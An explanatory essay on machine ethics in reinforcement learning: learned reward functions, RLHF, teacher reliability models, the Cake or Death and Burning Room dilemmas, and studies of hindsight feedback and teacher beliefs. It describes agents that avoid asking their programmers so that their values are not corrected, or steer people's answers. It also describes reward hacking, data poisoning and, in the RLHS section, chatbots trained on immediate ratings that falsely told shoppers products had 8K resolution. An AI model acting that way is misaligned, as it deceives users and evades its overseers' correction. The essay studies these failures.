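# Teaching ethics to a reinforcement learning agent: learned reward functions, norms and the choice of teachers

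## What does it mean to teach ethics to a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent receives a number, called a reward, for what it does, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The rule that assigns the rewards is the reward function. Machine ethics is the study of how an autonomous system could come to behave ethically. The reward function matters to machine ethics because the agent pursues whatever the function scores highly, so anyone who wants the agent to take care around people has to make the function reward that care.

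A programmer can write the ethical part of the score by hand, or the agent can learn it from people, who are then its teachers. An agent taught this way learns an ethical reward function, which is a reward function, or a separate part of one, meant to score how right or good the agent's conduct is. The task reward scores only the job the agent was built to do. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, a trained agent will typically have learned the strategy that maximises its reward and, "if all goes well", will thereby have learned to achieve the user's goal. But a household robot, for example, could maximise its reward without achieving its user's goal.

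### States, actions and returns

Suppose a woman asks her robot to quickly bring her reading glasses from the kitchen. The robot can squeeze past a toddler sitting on the corridor floor, or it can go through the dining room, which takes twice as long.

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) set out the standard vocabulary for a problem like this. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot, the glasses and the toddler are. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as rolling forward. The same action can lead to different states, each with some probability, since the toddler may get up and walk off. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function, R(s, a), gives a number for taking action a in state s.

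Rewards arrive over time, and the agent needs one total by which to compare policies. The usual total is the discounted return:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The best policy has the highest expected discounted return, meaning the average over everything that might happen. At first the agent usually does not know how the world responds to its actions, and sometimes it does not know the reward function either. It learns by acting, so it may harm people before it learns not to.

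Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 when the glasses reach the sofa, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot arrives at step 4 if it takes the corridor, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. It arrives at step 8 if it goes through the dining room, for a return of about 4.3. The toddler doesn't affect either return, so the robot takes the corridor because its return is higher.

If we add an ethical reward of −5 for squeezing past the child at step 2, the corridor's return falls to about 2.5 and the robot goes round. If the penalty is only −2, the corridor still earns about 4.9 and the robot squeezes past. The robot's choice changes at a penalty of roughly −2.8. Somebody's opinion about how bad it is to squeeze past the child, expressed as a number, therefore determines what the robot does, and the mathematics doesn't supply that number. The discount factor is also a moral choice,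 although it seldom looks like one. At 0.9 per step, a fall forty steps from now counts for about 1.5% as much as the same fall now.

### Writing the reward function or learning it

In the corridor, a designer could simply write in the −5, but a more complex setting would need a long list of such values. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives the example of a supermarket shopping agent. Its designer knows how to reward finding the items and checking out at the counter, but the agent will also come across lost children, wet floors and elderly shoppers who need help. Hand-crafted ethical patterns may also stop being valid when the situation changes.

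Early machine ethics was mostly "top-down", meaning that researchers built a theory or a set of principles into the machine. Abel and his co-authors reviewed several earlier systems before proposing reinforcement learning. In one, a robot checked each instruction against a set of logical conditions, such as whether the task would violate a normative principle, and refused instructions that failed. It could not reason about conditions that nobody had encoded. MedEthEx, an adviser for medical dilemmas, learned from past decisions which duties should outrank others, but people still had to supply the list of duties. Marcello Guarini removed the need for such a list by training a neural network on dilemmas labelled "permissible" or "impermissible". His network could not easily explain its verdicts, and it was very sensitive to the mix of examples. If one actor appeared in the training data more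 often than another, the network could learn different ethical rules for each of them.

That last result is a reason for caution about "bottom-up" methods in general, which learn ethical behaviour from data. Retzlaff and colleagues (2024) consider human input especially useful where a reward function is hard or impossible to define, and ethics seems to be such a case. But even when an agent learns from people, the designer still chooses the teachers, the situations in which they teach and the kind of signal they can send.

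### Demonstrations, comparisons and stated rules

The simplest signal is a demonstration. The woman fetches the glasses herself a few times, or steers the robot by remote control, and the robot records what she does. Copying her movements would be little use in a different house. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function that would explain her behaviour, on the assumption that she is pursuing one. The robot can then pursue that function in places where it never watched her.

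Several reward functions could explain the same demonstration. If the demonstrator walks through the dining room, she may be avoiding the child, the toys around the child, or the cold corridor tiles. More demonstrations, such as one with the toys but without the child, can rule out some of these explanations. The method also treats her conduct as evidence of what is worth doing, so if she is in a hurry and steps over the toddler, the robot learns that stepping over toddlers is acceptable.

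A teacher can also judge behaviour without performing it. She watches two recordings, one of the robot squeezing past the child and one of it going round, and picks the better. This is the comparison used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Retzlaff and colleagues point to in systems such as ChatGPT. In outline the procedure has three stages:

1. Teachers compare pairs of behaviours and record which one of each pair they prefer.
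2. Engineers train a reward model on those choices. The reward model is a second program that gives any behaviour a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the teachers' choices as well as possible.
3. The agent trains against the reward model, which stands in for the teachers and can score far more behaviour than they could ever watch.

Teachers can compare recordings of conduct that no decent demonstrator would act out, since the recordings can come from a simulator. But the agent then maximises a prediction of the teachers' approval, and where that prediction is wrong, it can score highly for behaviour they would have rejected.

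Finally, the teacher can state a rule, such as "never carry anything hot past a child." A rule like this covers cases that neither the teacher nor the robot has met. But the robot needs something it can compute, and the rule doesn't define how hot counts as "hot" or how near counts as "past." A norm is a standard for what is required, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances, and norm specification means putting a norm into a form that an agent can learn from or be checked against. Abel and colleagues pointed to existing algorithms that learn from demonstrations, human feedback and natural language, and expected that researchers could incorporate them into an ethical learner.

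The Montreal AI Ethics Institute sorts human input into instruction, evaluation and cooperation, and counts some very indirect behaviour as teaching. Pushing a robot arm onto a better path is instruction. Someone who keeps using a recommender system is evaluating it through the record of her engagement, probably without knowing that she is teaching it.

*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) groups inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF as methods that learn morality without anyone specifying a moral framework. Their appeal is that they are adaptable and can learn preferences that people hold but would struggle to formalise. The paper also warns that an agent may exploit a reward that only approximates what people wanted (reward hacking), or that an adversary may poison the data. The whole approach relies on a well-specified learning signal, so how that signal is produced matters a good deal.

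### A model of the teacher's choice

To learn from comparisons, the agent needs an assumption about how a teacher's choices relate to her values. People are not perfectly consistent, and the same woman may pick the corridor recording on Monday and the dining-room one on Tuesday. The standard assumption is that better behaviour wins more often, and wins more often still when it is better by a wide margin. Write r_i and r_j for the rewards of behaviours i and j. The probability that the teacher prefers i to j is then

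P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_i − r_j)))

The teacher's reliability parameter, β (beta), measures how closely her choices follow the reward function that the agent attributes to her. At β = 0, the formula gives a probability of one half whatever the rewards are. If the reward for i is higher than the reward for j by exactly 1, a teacher with β = 0.5 prefers i with a probability of about 0.62, and a teacher with β = 3 prefers it with a probability of about 0.95. As β grows without limit, the probability that the teacher picks the better behaviour approaches 1.

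The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Because β multiplies that difference, the choices alone determine only the product of the two. Suppose that the true difference is 1 and that a teacher with β = 0.5 picks i about 62 times in 100. If the agent wrongly assumes β = 3, it infers a difference of about 0.17. An agent that overestimates a teacher's reliability therefore underestimates how strongly the teacher prefers one option to the other.

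A split of 62 to 38 may come from one careless teacher who made all hundred choices, or from a hundred people who made one choice each, with 62 firmly on one side and 38 just as firmly on the other. An agent that assumes a single reward function and a single β cannot distinguish the two cases, and it treats the 38 as noise. That may be harmless when the question is which of two routes is smoother, but when the question is about right and wrong, the 38 may be a minority with a considered view.

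### The question that Abel, MacGlashan and Littman left open

A 2016 paper presents two toy dilemmas in which an uncertain agent can ask what is ethical, and the answer removes all its doubt. Its authors knew this was a strong assumption, and teaching is the third of the paper's five open problems. The concern is that an agent that has learned what is ethical in one scenario might apply the lesson in another. For example, a robot that learns from a brisk adult in a house without children may behave the same way in a house with a toddler. The paper therefore asks who ought to teach the agents and how to manage conflicts between different teachers.

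They sketched two answers in a sentence each. In the first, only one person teaches the agent and takes responsibility for what it does. The advantages are that there is no conflict to manage and everyone knows whom to blame. But it avoids conflict by leaving the other people out. If the woman on the sofa is the only teacher, the toddler's father, who lives in the same house and might set the penalty at −50, has no say in how the robot passes his child.

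Under the second answer, which the paper calls utilitarian, the agent learns each person's preferences and then maximises "some combination" of them, so the father's preferences now count. The difficulty is now how to combine them. This is a problem of aggregation, which means turning the judgements of several teachers into one ranking, reward function or decision. If she says −2 and he says −50, the average is −26 and the robot goes round. If the robot takes a vote among five adults and three of them say −2, it squeezes past. The paper does not choose between such rules. The second answer also does not really settle who ought to teach, unless it means that everybody should, and equally, including people whose moral judgement is bad.

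### Whose ethics the published systems use

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) systematically reviews work where the two fields overlap. The review found that the number of papers had risen steadily since 2020, with a peak in 2023, and that researchers showed little interest in making agents follow a specific moral theory. Many of the systems put ethics into the reward or objective, either as an extra reward alongside the task reward or as a constraint. The review recommends that the field treat this approach as established and focus on how to represent ethics in those rewards and constraints.

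The survey also covers whose ethics each agent was meant to emulate. Of the 17 papers its table assigns to a source, the designer, developer or researcher decides in four, human experts or demonstrators in three, teams of humans and machines in three, the algorithm's users in two, and co-operative humans in two. The remaining three are listed as "others (unspecified)". More importantly, most of the algorithms in the survey come with no explicit statement of who decides what is right or wrong. In those cases, the most likely candidate is whoever wrote the reward function or picked the training data.

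The table has no row for a group of teachers who disagree. Most of the sources it names are closer to the first sketch from 2016, with one person or one kind of person in charge, than to the second. The reviewers see difficulties with several of them. Designers who decide the ethics have to codify human values, though the examples can be modest. One film recommender leaves certain films out of the results for underage users. Experts who demonstrate should know about competing ethical perspectives, or the agent will learn one specific morality from them. When the agent learns from co-operative humans and teammates, it is vital to find out exactly what it has learned. Letting users specify the ethics shifts responsibility from the developer to the user, and the reviewers worry that so much customisation would make a system troublesome to use. I think a more serious objection, absent from their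 discussion of usability, is that the user and the person at risk are often different people, as they are in the corridor.

Vishwanath and her co-authors warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods shaped by the moral sensitivities of the people who happen to develop them. They urge researchers to identify and report the ethical assumptions in their implementations, since anyone who extends the work may otherwise pass on the same biases. Readers would at least learn from such reports who taught an agent, but not whether those people were fit to teach it or what the agent should have done if they disagreed.

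## How can an agent learn what is ethical while it is acting?

An agent that is already at work has to act before its teachers have finished teaching it. The robot that fetches the glasses may meet the toddler on its first morning in the house, before it knows how much the family minds it passing close to the child. It could act on its best guess, take the slow route to be safe, or stop and ask somebody. Abel and colleagues proposed a single calculation that covers all of these options. They treat what is ethical as another fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly, and asking a question as another action it can take.

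### Ethics as a hidden fact

The ordinary model of states, actions and rewards assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops this assumption. Part of the state is hidden, and after each action the agent receives an observation, which is a clue about the hidden part. The model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. From these clues the agent works out a belief, b(s), which is the probability it gives to s being the true state. The value of a policy π is then an average over the states that the agent considers possible:

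value of π = Σₛ b(s) × V_π(s)

Here V_π(s) is the total reward that the policy would earn on average if s were the true state.

Abel and colleagues place the ethical reward function, which they call the ethical utility function, in the hidden part of the state. Two houses could therefore be physically identical, even though squeezing past the child is a small matter in one and a serious matter in the other. The robot can't tell from its camera which house it is in, but it can find out by asking the father, because his answer depends on which house it is. Asking takes a little time and leaves the house unchanged, but it changes the robot's belief.

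An agent following the best policy in a POMDP considers the information an action provides as well as its reward, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule about when to ask. The agent asks if the answer is likely to improve its later choices enough to outweigh the reward lost by asking.

No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP that runs forever, and even with a fixed number of steps the problem is intractable in general. Abel and colleagues therefore call for approximate methods with a guaranteed limit on their error, so that the agent never strays too far from the best ethical behaviour. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reports that an agent learning by trial and error can, in the worst case, need a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of states to reach a goal.

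### Why an agent might avoid the question

The hidden-fact formulation responds to a problem described in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). An agent that is learning values already has some, and it uses them to decide what to do next, including whether to ask. It may therefore steer its learning towards values that suit it, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

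His agent has a set of candidate utility functions. Write C(u) for the statement that candidate u is the correct one, w for a possible world (a whole course of events) and e for the evidence so far. The agent chooses the action a that makes this sum largest:

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

For each world that its action might lead to, the agent scores the outcome by every candidate function and weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct in that world. It then averages over these worlds. Calling a candidate "correct" requires no heavy philosophical commitment, because Armstrong defines a moral fact as a fact that programmers have made relevant to the agent's morality.

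Cake or Death is a toy problem for testing the agent, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent gives a 50% probability that baking people cakes is right and a 50% probability that killing them is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It earns 1 for the cake if baking is right, 1 for each death if killing is right, and nothing for the wrong choice. It can also ask its programmer first, without penalty.

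Armstrong first considers a formula with a small error, in which the probability that u is correct depends on the evidence and the action but not on the world that results. The agent expects to obey whatever answer it gets, but it scores that obedience by its present, divided values. A cake counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, so asking is worth the average, 1. Causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

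The formula above avoids this mistake. In a world where the programmer says "cake", the agent gives cake its full value of 1, and asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. But a second problem arises if the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay divided and three deaths still score 1.5, so again it prefers not to ask. A comment under *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* compares this to a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie and takes it without asking, because for him it only becomes wrong once she has said so.

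Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". An answer may move the agent's probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but no action may change the average probability the agent expects to end up with. If the agent knows the answer would be "cake", it must already value cake.

Even this condition is too weak when a statement mixes values with ordinary facts. Suppose that either cake or death is easy to make and the other is hard, so the agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. It will find out which is which before it chooses. It plans to make the easy one, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Cake and death would remain equally likely to be right, so the condition holds, but the agent's expected score would fall to 1, so it would rather not listen.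 Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as "cake is easy". He admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that this requirement may be too strong to be useful.

He then turns to a different design, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from function u to function v, its score becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

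plus a constant. E stands for an expected value. The agent gives up what it expects to gain under v and receives what it would have expected under u, so the switch brings neither profit nor loss. It has no motive to block a lesson. But it has no motive to seek one either, as Abel and colleagues point out, and Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

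### Cake or Death with a fixed answer

Abel and colleagues rebuild the same problem as a POMDP. The hidden state is either "cake" or "death", and a third state marks the end of the problem. Baking or killing ends it. Asking leaves the state as it was and produces an answer that always matches the truth. The agent has three policies worth comparing:

| Policy | If cake is right | If death is right | At even belief |
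|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Van Otterlo (2017), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, wrote the problem as a program in a probabilistic logic language and got the same three values.

The objective in this version stays fixed while the agent learns. Only the agent's estimate of its score changes, so it can't make the objective easier by avoiding information. For example, an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" already believes that the hidden state is "cake", and in that state killing earns 0. A hidden state specifies what would happen under every choice, including what the programmer would have said. A commenter on *Cake, or death!*, an earlier post on the problem, had made a similar point, that the second problem seems to go away if a "world" specifies all of this.

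The agent also no longer has a reason to avoid the mixed statement. Before the source speaks, the agent thinks the moral option is equally likely to be the easy one or the hard one. Knowing which it is would be worth 3 if it is the easy one and 1 if it is the hard one. That averages 2, compared with 1.5 for acting without the report. If the agent already foresees the bad news, it expects only 1 anyway, so avoiding the report gains it nothing.

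All of this depends on the agent being unable to change the hidden fact. In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong gave the example of a designer who defines the right answer as whatever the human says when asked. The agent can then gain by forcing the human to give the answer that suits it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a learning process avoids this bias if the values are fixed before the agent's first action, as people usually assume. Armstrong agreed, but said that this is not easy to arrange and that most proposals for value learning violate the assumption. In the POMDP version, the companion reports a fact that was already true before the agent asked.

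When the agent considers both possibilities equally likely, the answer is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent asks if asking reduces its reward by less than 0.5 and kills if the reduction is larger. Abel and colleagues leave discounting out of this example, but asking first delays the agent's action by one step. With a discount factor γ, the asking policy is therefore worth 2γ, and the agent kills without asking if γ is below 0.75.

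Asking gains the agent 0.5 because, when an agent kills at once and turns out to be wrong, the model counts only the lost chance to bake a cake. Van Otterlo extends the problem to seven potential victims, with a reward of 1 for each. Killing at once is then worth 3.5 and asking is worth 4, so asking still gains 0.5. Adding a penalty of −3 for killing three people wrongly raises the gain from asking to 1.5. At even belief, killing at once is then worth 0, baking, the best choice without asking, is worth 0.5, and asking is worth 2.

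Abel and colleagues argue that such an agent avoids exploratory actions that could bring a very large penalty. For example, they say it wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether doing so is unethical. This holds if the reward function penalizes the experiments and the agent gives enough weight to the possibility that they are wrong. Cake or Death as written has no penalty for a wrongful killing, so it would offer no such protection.

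### Burning Room

Asking is free in Cake or Death. In the second dilemma, Burning Room, a question costs something and the uncertainty is more lifelike. A person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. A can of soda is not worth a wrecked robot, but a beloved pet may be. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it and destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire, but the object burns before the robot gets there with probability 0.05. The rewards are:

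- 10 for bringing the object out by the short route and 6 by the long route, since sooner is better
- −10 if the object is destroyed
- −20 if the robot is destroyed and the person cares more about the robot, or −5 if the person cares more about the object
- −0.5 for asking

Without a fire, the robot takes the short route and earns 10. With a fire, according to Abel and colleagues, it should ask first, then take the short route if the object matters more and the long route if the robot does. (Their list of observations contains the two answers and a blank but nothing about fire, so the robot must learn of the fire in some way they don't model.) In a fire, they value the long route at 5.7. The short route is worth 6.5 if the object matters more and −11 if the robot does. Asking is worth −0.5 + 6.5γ if the object matters more and −0.5 + 5.7γ if the robot does.

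These values do not support the conclusion if the robot thinks both preferences equally likely. The following results are recalculated from the paper's printed values and do not appear in the paper. Even without discounting, asking has an expected value of −0.5 + (6.5 + 5.7)/2 = 5.6. Taking the long route without asking has a value of 5.7, so the robot should do that instead. Abel and colleagues do not state the robot's starting belief for this dilemma. On their printed values, asking is the best policy only if the robot is between 62.5% and about 97% sure that the object matters more.

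The printed values also come from inconsistent readings of the rewards. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the −10 when the object burns. With that penalty, the long route is worth 5.2. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20), which means the reward for the object counts only if the robot survives. But the 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which means the object gets out safely even when the robot burns.

The table gives the values under each consistent reading. They assume even belief and no discounting, and they include the penalty on the long route. After hearing the answer, the robot takes whichever route is then better.

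| If the robot burns, the object... | Long route | Short route, object matters more | Short route, robot matters more | Ask first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (values as printed) | 5.7 | 6.5 | −11 | 5.6 | Long route |
| gets out safely | 5.2 | 6.5 | −4 | 5.35 | Ask first |
| stays behind, with no penalty | 5.2 | −0.5 | −11 | 4.7 | Long route |
| burns too, for −10 | 5.2 | −7.5 | −18 | 4.7 | Long route |

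Asking helps on only one of the three consistent readings, and only by 0.15. A discount factor below about 0.974 removes that advantage. On the other two readings, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so the answer could not change what the robot does, and asking loses 0.5.

The mistake affects the example but not the method. A correct POMDP solver would find the best policy for any of these reward functions, and sometimes that policy is not to ask. But the example shows how fragile the decision to consult a person can be. A designer who forgets to specify what happens to the object when the robot burns may unintentionally produce a robot that doesn't ask.

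### Is the policy moral only by accident?

In *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik credit the approach with having a standard for what is moral, which many other approaches lack. The standard is the "true" ethical utility function, so it makes sense to call an action right or wrong by it. However, they don't accept that Cake or Death shows an agent learning to act morally.

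Knoks and Slavkovik object that asking first is only one of the morally optimal policies in the example. If baking a cake is right, an agent that bakes immediately earns the same reward as one that asks first. So the example doesn't show that reinforcement learning reliably identifies moral policies. They also object that the policy of asking first is moral only incidentally. Abel and colleagues call it sensible because it maximises expected reward, whereas Knoks and Slavkovik hold that a policy is moral because of how it performs on the moral reward.

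A defender can answer that expected reward and moral reward are the same in Cake or Death, since the model contains no task reward or self-interest that could make them differ. The only remaining difference is that expected reward averages over what the agent doesn't know. Baking at once is optimal if cake is right, but the agent can't know that without asking, and its best blind guess would be to kill. Asking first is the only one of the three policies that is optimal in both states. Someone who serves wild mushrooms without consulting the expert in the kitchen has not acted well just because the guests survive. I find this reply convincing for Cake or Death.

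It works less well for Burning Room, which Knoks and Slavkovik don't discuss. The reward function there combines the person's attachment to an object, the robot's survival and a preference for quick delivery, without marking any of them as moral. A robot that risks the fire to earn the four extra points for speed is maximising the reward, and one could fairly call its good conduct incidental.

Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that agents that learn from human training or feedback can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. The POMDP agent can do slightly better, since it can report what it believed and what its companion told it. But the companion's statement doesn't explain why killing three people would be right.

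Their last complaint, which they consider less significant, is that the moral theory in the example is very odd. They compare it to an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, and so asks first. The defender can reply that the "death" state is only a hypothesis, which the agent can rule out by asking. That reply holds as long as there is somebody to ask. Without a companion, the agent kills as soon as it gives the "death" state a probability above 25%, because killing is worth 3 in that state and baking is worth 1 in the other. A hypothesis's influence on the agent depends on the size of its rewards as well as its probability, so a designer can't safely add a monstrous one for completeness.

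### One true function, and a person who knows it

Both dilemmas assume that one of the candidate ethical utility functions is the true one. An agent that considers only cake and death can never learn that people would rather be left alone, whatever they tell it. The true function doesn't have to rest on moral facts that hold independently of people. It may be the one that people want the agent to follow, but then it depends on which people those are.

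The two dilemmas also differ in what the agent needs to learn. In Burning Room the hidden fact is what one person prefers, and that person can reasonably be expected to know it. In Cake or Death the hidden fact is what is ethical, and the companion is assumed to know it. The formalism treats both the same way. The woman on the sofa can tell her robot how soon she wants her glasses, but her preference doesn't settle whether it is all right to squeeze past somebody else's child. If the child's father disagrees with her, there may be no single function for the hidden state to contain. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) weighs several moral theories against each other instead of assuming that one is true.

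Both dilemmas also assume a single companion who is never wrong. The gain of 0.5 in Cake or Death is therefore the most that any answer could be worth when the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be ethical, and a companion who is sometimes wrong is worth less. In *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can ask either Happy Harry, who will answer "cake", or Gory Gertrude, who will answer "death", so it can choose which answer it hears.

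## How do observed outcomes change a learned reward function?

Suppose the robot squeezes past the toddler and the child falls over. From the fall alone, the robot could learn that squeezing past causes falls more often than it had estimated, and update its predictions about what its actions cause. It would need other information to learn that a fall is worse than it had assumed and change its reward function.

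Suppose the robot's ethical reward for a fall is −50 and it initially estimates that one pass in 50 causes a fall. Squeezing past then has an expected ethical reward of −1, so the robot takes the corridor. After several falls, it revises its estimate to one pass in ten. The expected ethical reward drops to −5, well below the roughly −2.8 at which the corridor stops being worthwhile, so the robot goes round. This changes the robot's behaviour but not its reward function.

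Suppose the robot doesn't know whether this family scores a fall at −50 or at −2. In the POMDP of Abel and colleagues, an observation changes the agent's belief only if it is more likely in one hidden state than in another. Children fall about as often in either kind of family, so the fall doesn't change the robot's belief, but the father's shout does, because a father who scores the fall at −50 is more likely to shout. An outcome is evidence about a reward function only once somebody has judged it, which is one reason the agent needs human teachers.

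### Updating on one judgement

Suppose the robot is considering two reward functions and gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the first, going round the child scores 2 more than squeezing past. Under the second, which puts more weight on speed, going round scores 1 less. A teacher with a reliability parameter β of 1 watches both recordings and prefers going round. The choice formula from the first section gives the probability of that preference under each function:

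P(she prefers going round | first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

P(she prefers going round | second) = 1 / (1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.27

Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the robot's earlier belief in that function and divides by the total:

P(first | her choice) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The second function still has a probability of 0.23 because a teacher who held it would pick going round about a quarter of the time. If she makes the same choice again, independently of the first choice, the probability of the first function rises to about 0.91. If she had preferred squeezing past in the first choice, that probability would have fallen to about 0.14.

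The more reliable the robot assumes she is (the higher β is), the more a single choice changes its belief. One choice raises the probability of the first reward function from 0.5 to about 0.66 if β is 0.5, and to about 0.95 if β is 3. If β is 0, the robot treats her choice as random and the probability stays at 0.5.

This update also satisfies Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Before she answers, the robot thinks there is a probability of about 0.57 that she will prefer going round. Its belief in the first function will rise to 0.77 if she does and fall to 0.14 if she doesn't. Weighted by probability, these average to the 0.5 it started with, so the robot can't expect to shift its values in a chosen direction just by asking her.

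Developers of large systems usually train a single reward model and adjust its scores slightly after each new choice the teacher makes, rather than keep a list of candidate functions with a probability for each. Both methods assume that the teacher knows what she is comparing.

### Judging before and after the consequences

A teacher who judges an action as soon as the agent has taken it may have to predict its consequences, and the agent can influence her prediction. If a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has the resolution she needs, she will probably rate the advice highly, and only find out whether it was true when she switches the television on.

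Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the first kind of judgement foresight and the second hindsight. Under foresight, the agent earns reward for raising the teacher's expectations, whether or not the outcome meets them. The paper's remedy is hindsight simulation. After the agent gives its advice and the user makes a decision, a second model, called a world model, simulates the outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. This lets the evaluator see bad outcomes without anyone having to suffer them. The simulation leaves out what the agent said, so the agent can't gain by exaggerating how good the outcome will be. If the world model is inaccurate, the feedback will be too.

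The researchers tested this on chatbots that advised simulated customers in a marketplace. Each customer chose among three products or bought nothing, and only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model served as the customer, the world model and the judge, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. When the judge gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. When the judge gave feedback with hindsight, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

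Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product. Those who hadn't bought anything got no new information.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
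|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are almost the same, so somebody who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a judgement matters when the teacher can check the outcome against a fixed requirement, such as the "must have 8K resolution" that the researchers supplied. In an ethical case, people who have seen the same outcome may still disagree about how bad it was. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

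Judging by outcomes is also difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose squeezing past causes a fall once in 50 times, and the teacher, judging afterwards, prefers the quick route whenever nobody falls. If the reward model's input includes only which route the robot took, the quick route wins 49 out of 50 comparisons and gets the higher score, however bad a fall is. If the input also includes the fall, the reward model can learn to give falls a low score. The robot can then combine that score with its own estimate of how often falls happen.

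### What the teacher believes about the robot's abilities

A teacher who prefers the corridor recording may not mind the robot passing close to the child, or she may mind but assume that the robot steers perfectly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a model of choice that includes such assumptions. Teachers in this model judge an action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as they imagine it would. The formula has the same form as the one above, but it replaces the rewards with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the imagined agent's usual behaviour in that state.

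In the smallest example, an agent can choose a safe action, which earns nothing, or a risky action, after which it makes a second choice and can win or lose. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent will then lose less than half the time. A teacher who sees only the first step and believes the agent is competent will prefer the risky action. If the agent in fact loses more often than it wins, training on her preference leaves it worse off than if it had chosen the safe action. A teacher who underrates a competent agent will prefer the safe action, and the agent learns to give up a gain.

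The researchers prove a limit on the harm from a teacher's mistaken beliefs in a simplified setting, where preferences contain no noise and the agent stores a separate choice for every state. If the teacher's belief about the value of one action is wrong by δ, the trained agent's expected return is at most δ/(1 − γ) lower than it would have been with the best beliefs. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this limit is ten times the teacher's error.

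They also trained agents in a small grid world with a goal and two cliff squares. Each agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and a simulated teacher had an estimate of that fraction, which could be wrong. When the agent never moved at random, a teacher who assumed this produced an average return of 7.92, and a teacher who assumed that half the moves were random produced 3.47. When half the moves were random, a teacher who assumed none were produced −8.45, compared with −7.36 for an accurate teacher, because the agent learned to walk beside the cliffs. But the accurate teacher did not always do better. When 10% of the moves were random, an accurate teacher produced 1.47 and a teacher who assumed none were random produced 3.11.

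Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs by asking participants to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Every video showed legal driving, but in each pair one drive was quicker and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

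The study shows that teachers' beliefs about the agent can change their preferences. It didn't train a car on those preferences, so it doesn't show how much better the car would have driven with well-informed teachers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing teachers a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, and repeating this throughout training. This seems sensible for ethical teaching too. If the father prefers the dining room because he thinks the robot is clumsy, his preference may be out of date once the robot has learned to steer. But better steering may not change his preference if his reason is that the robot frightens his child. The robot can't tell which reason he has from the comparison alone.

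### When the teacher sees only part of what happened

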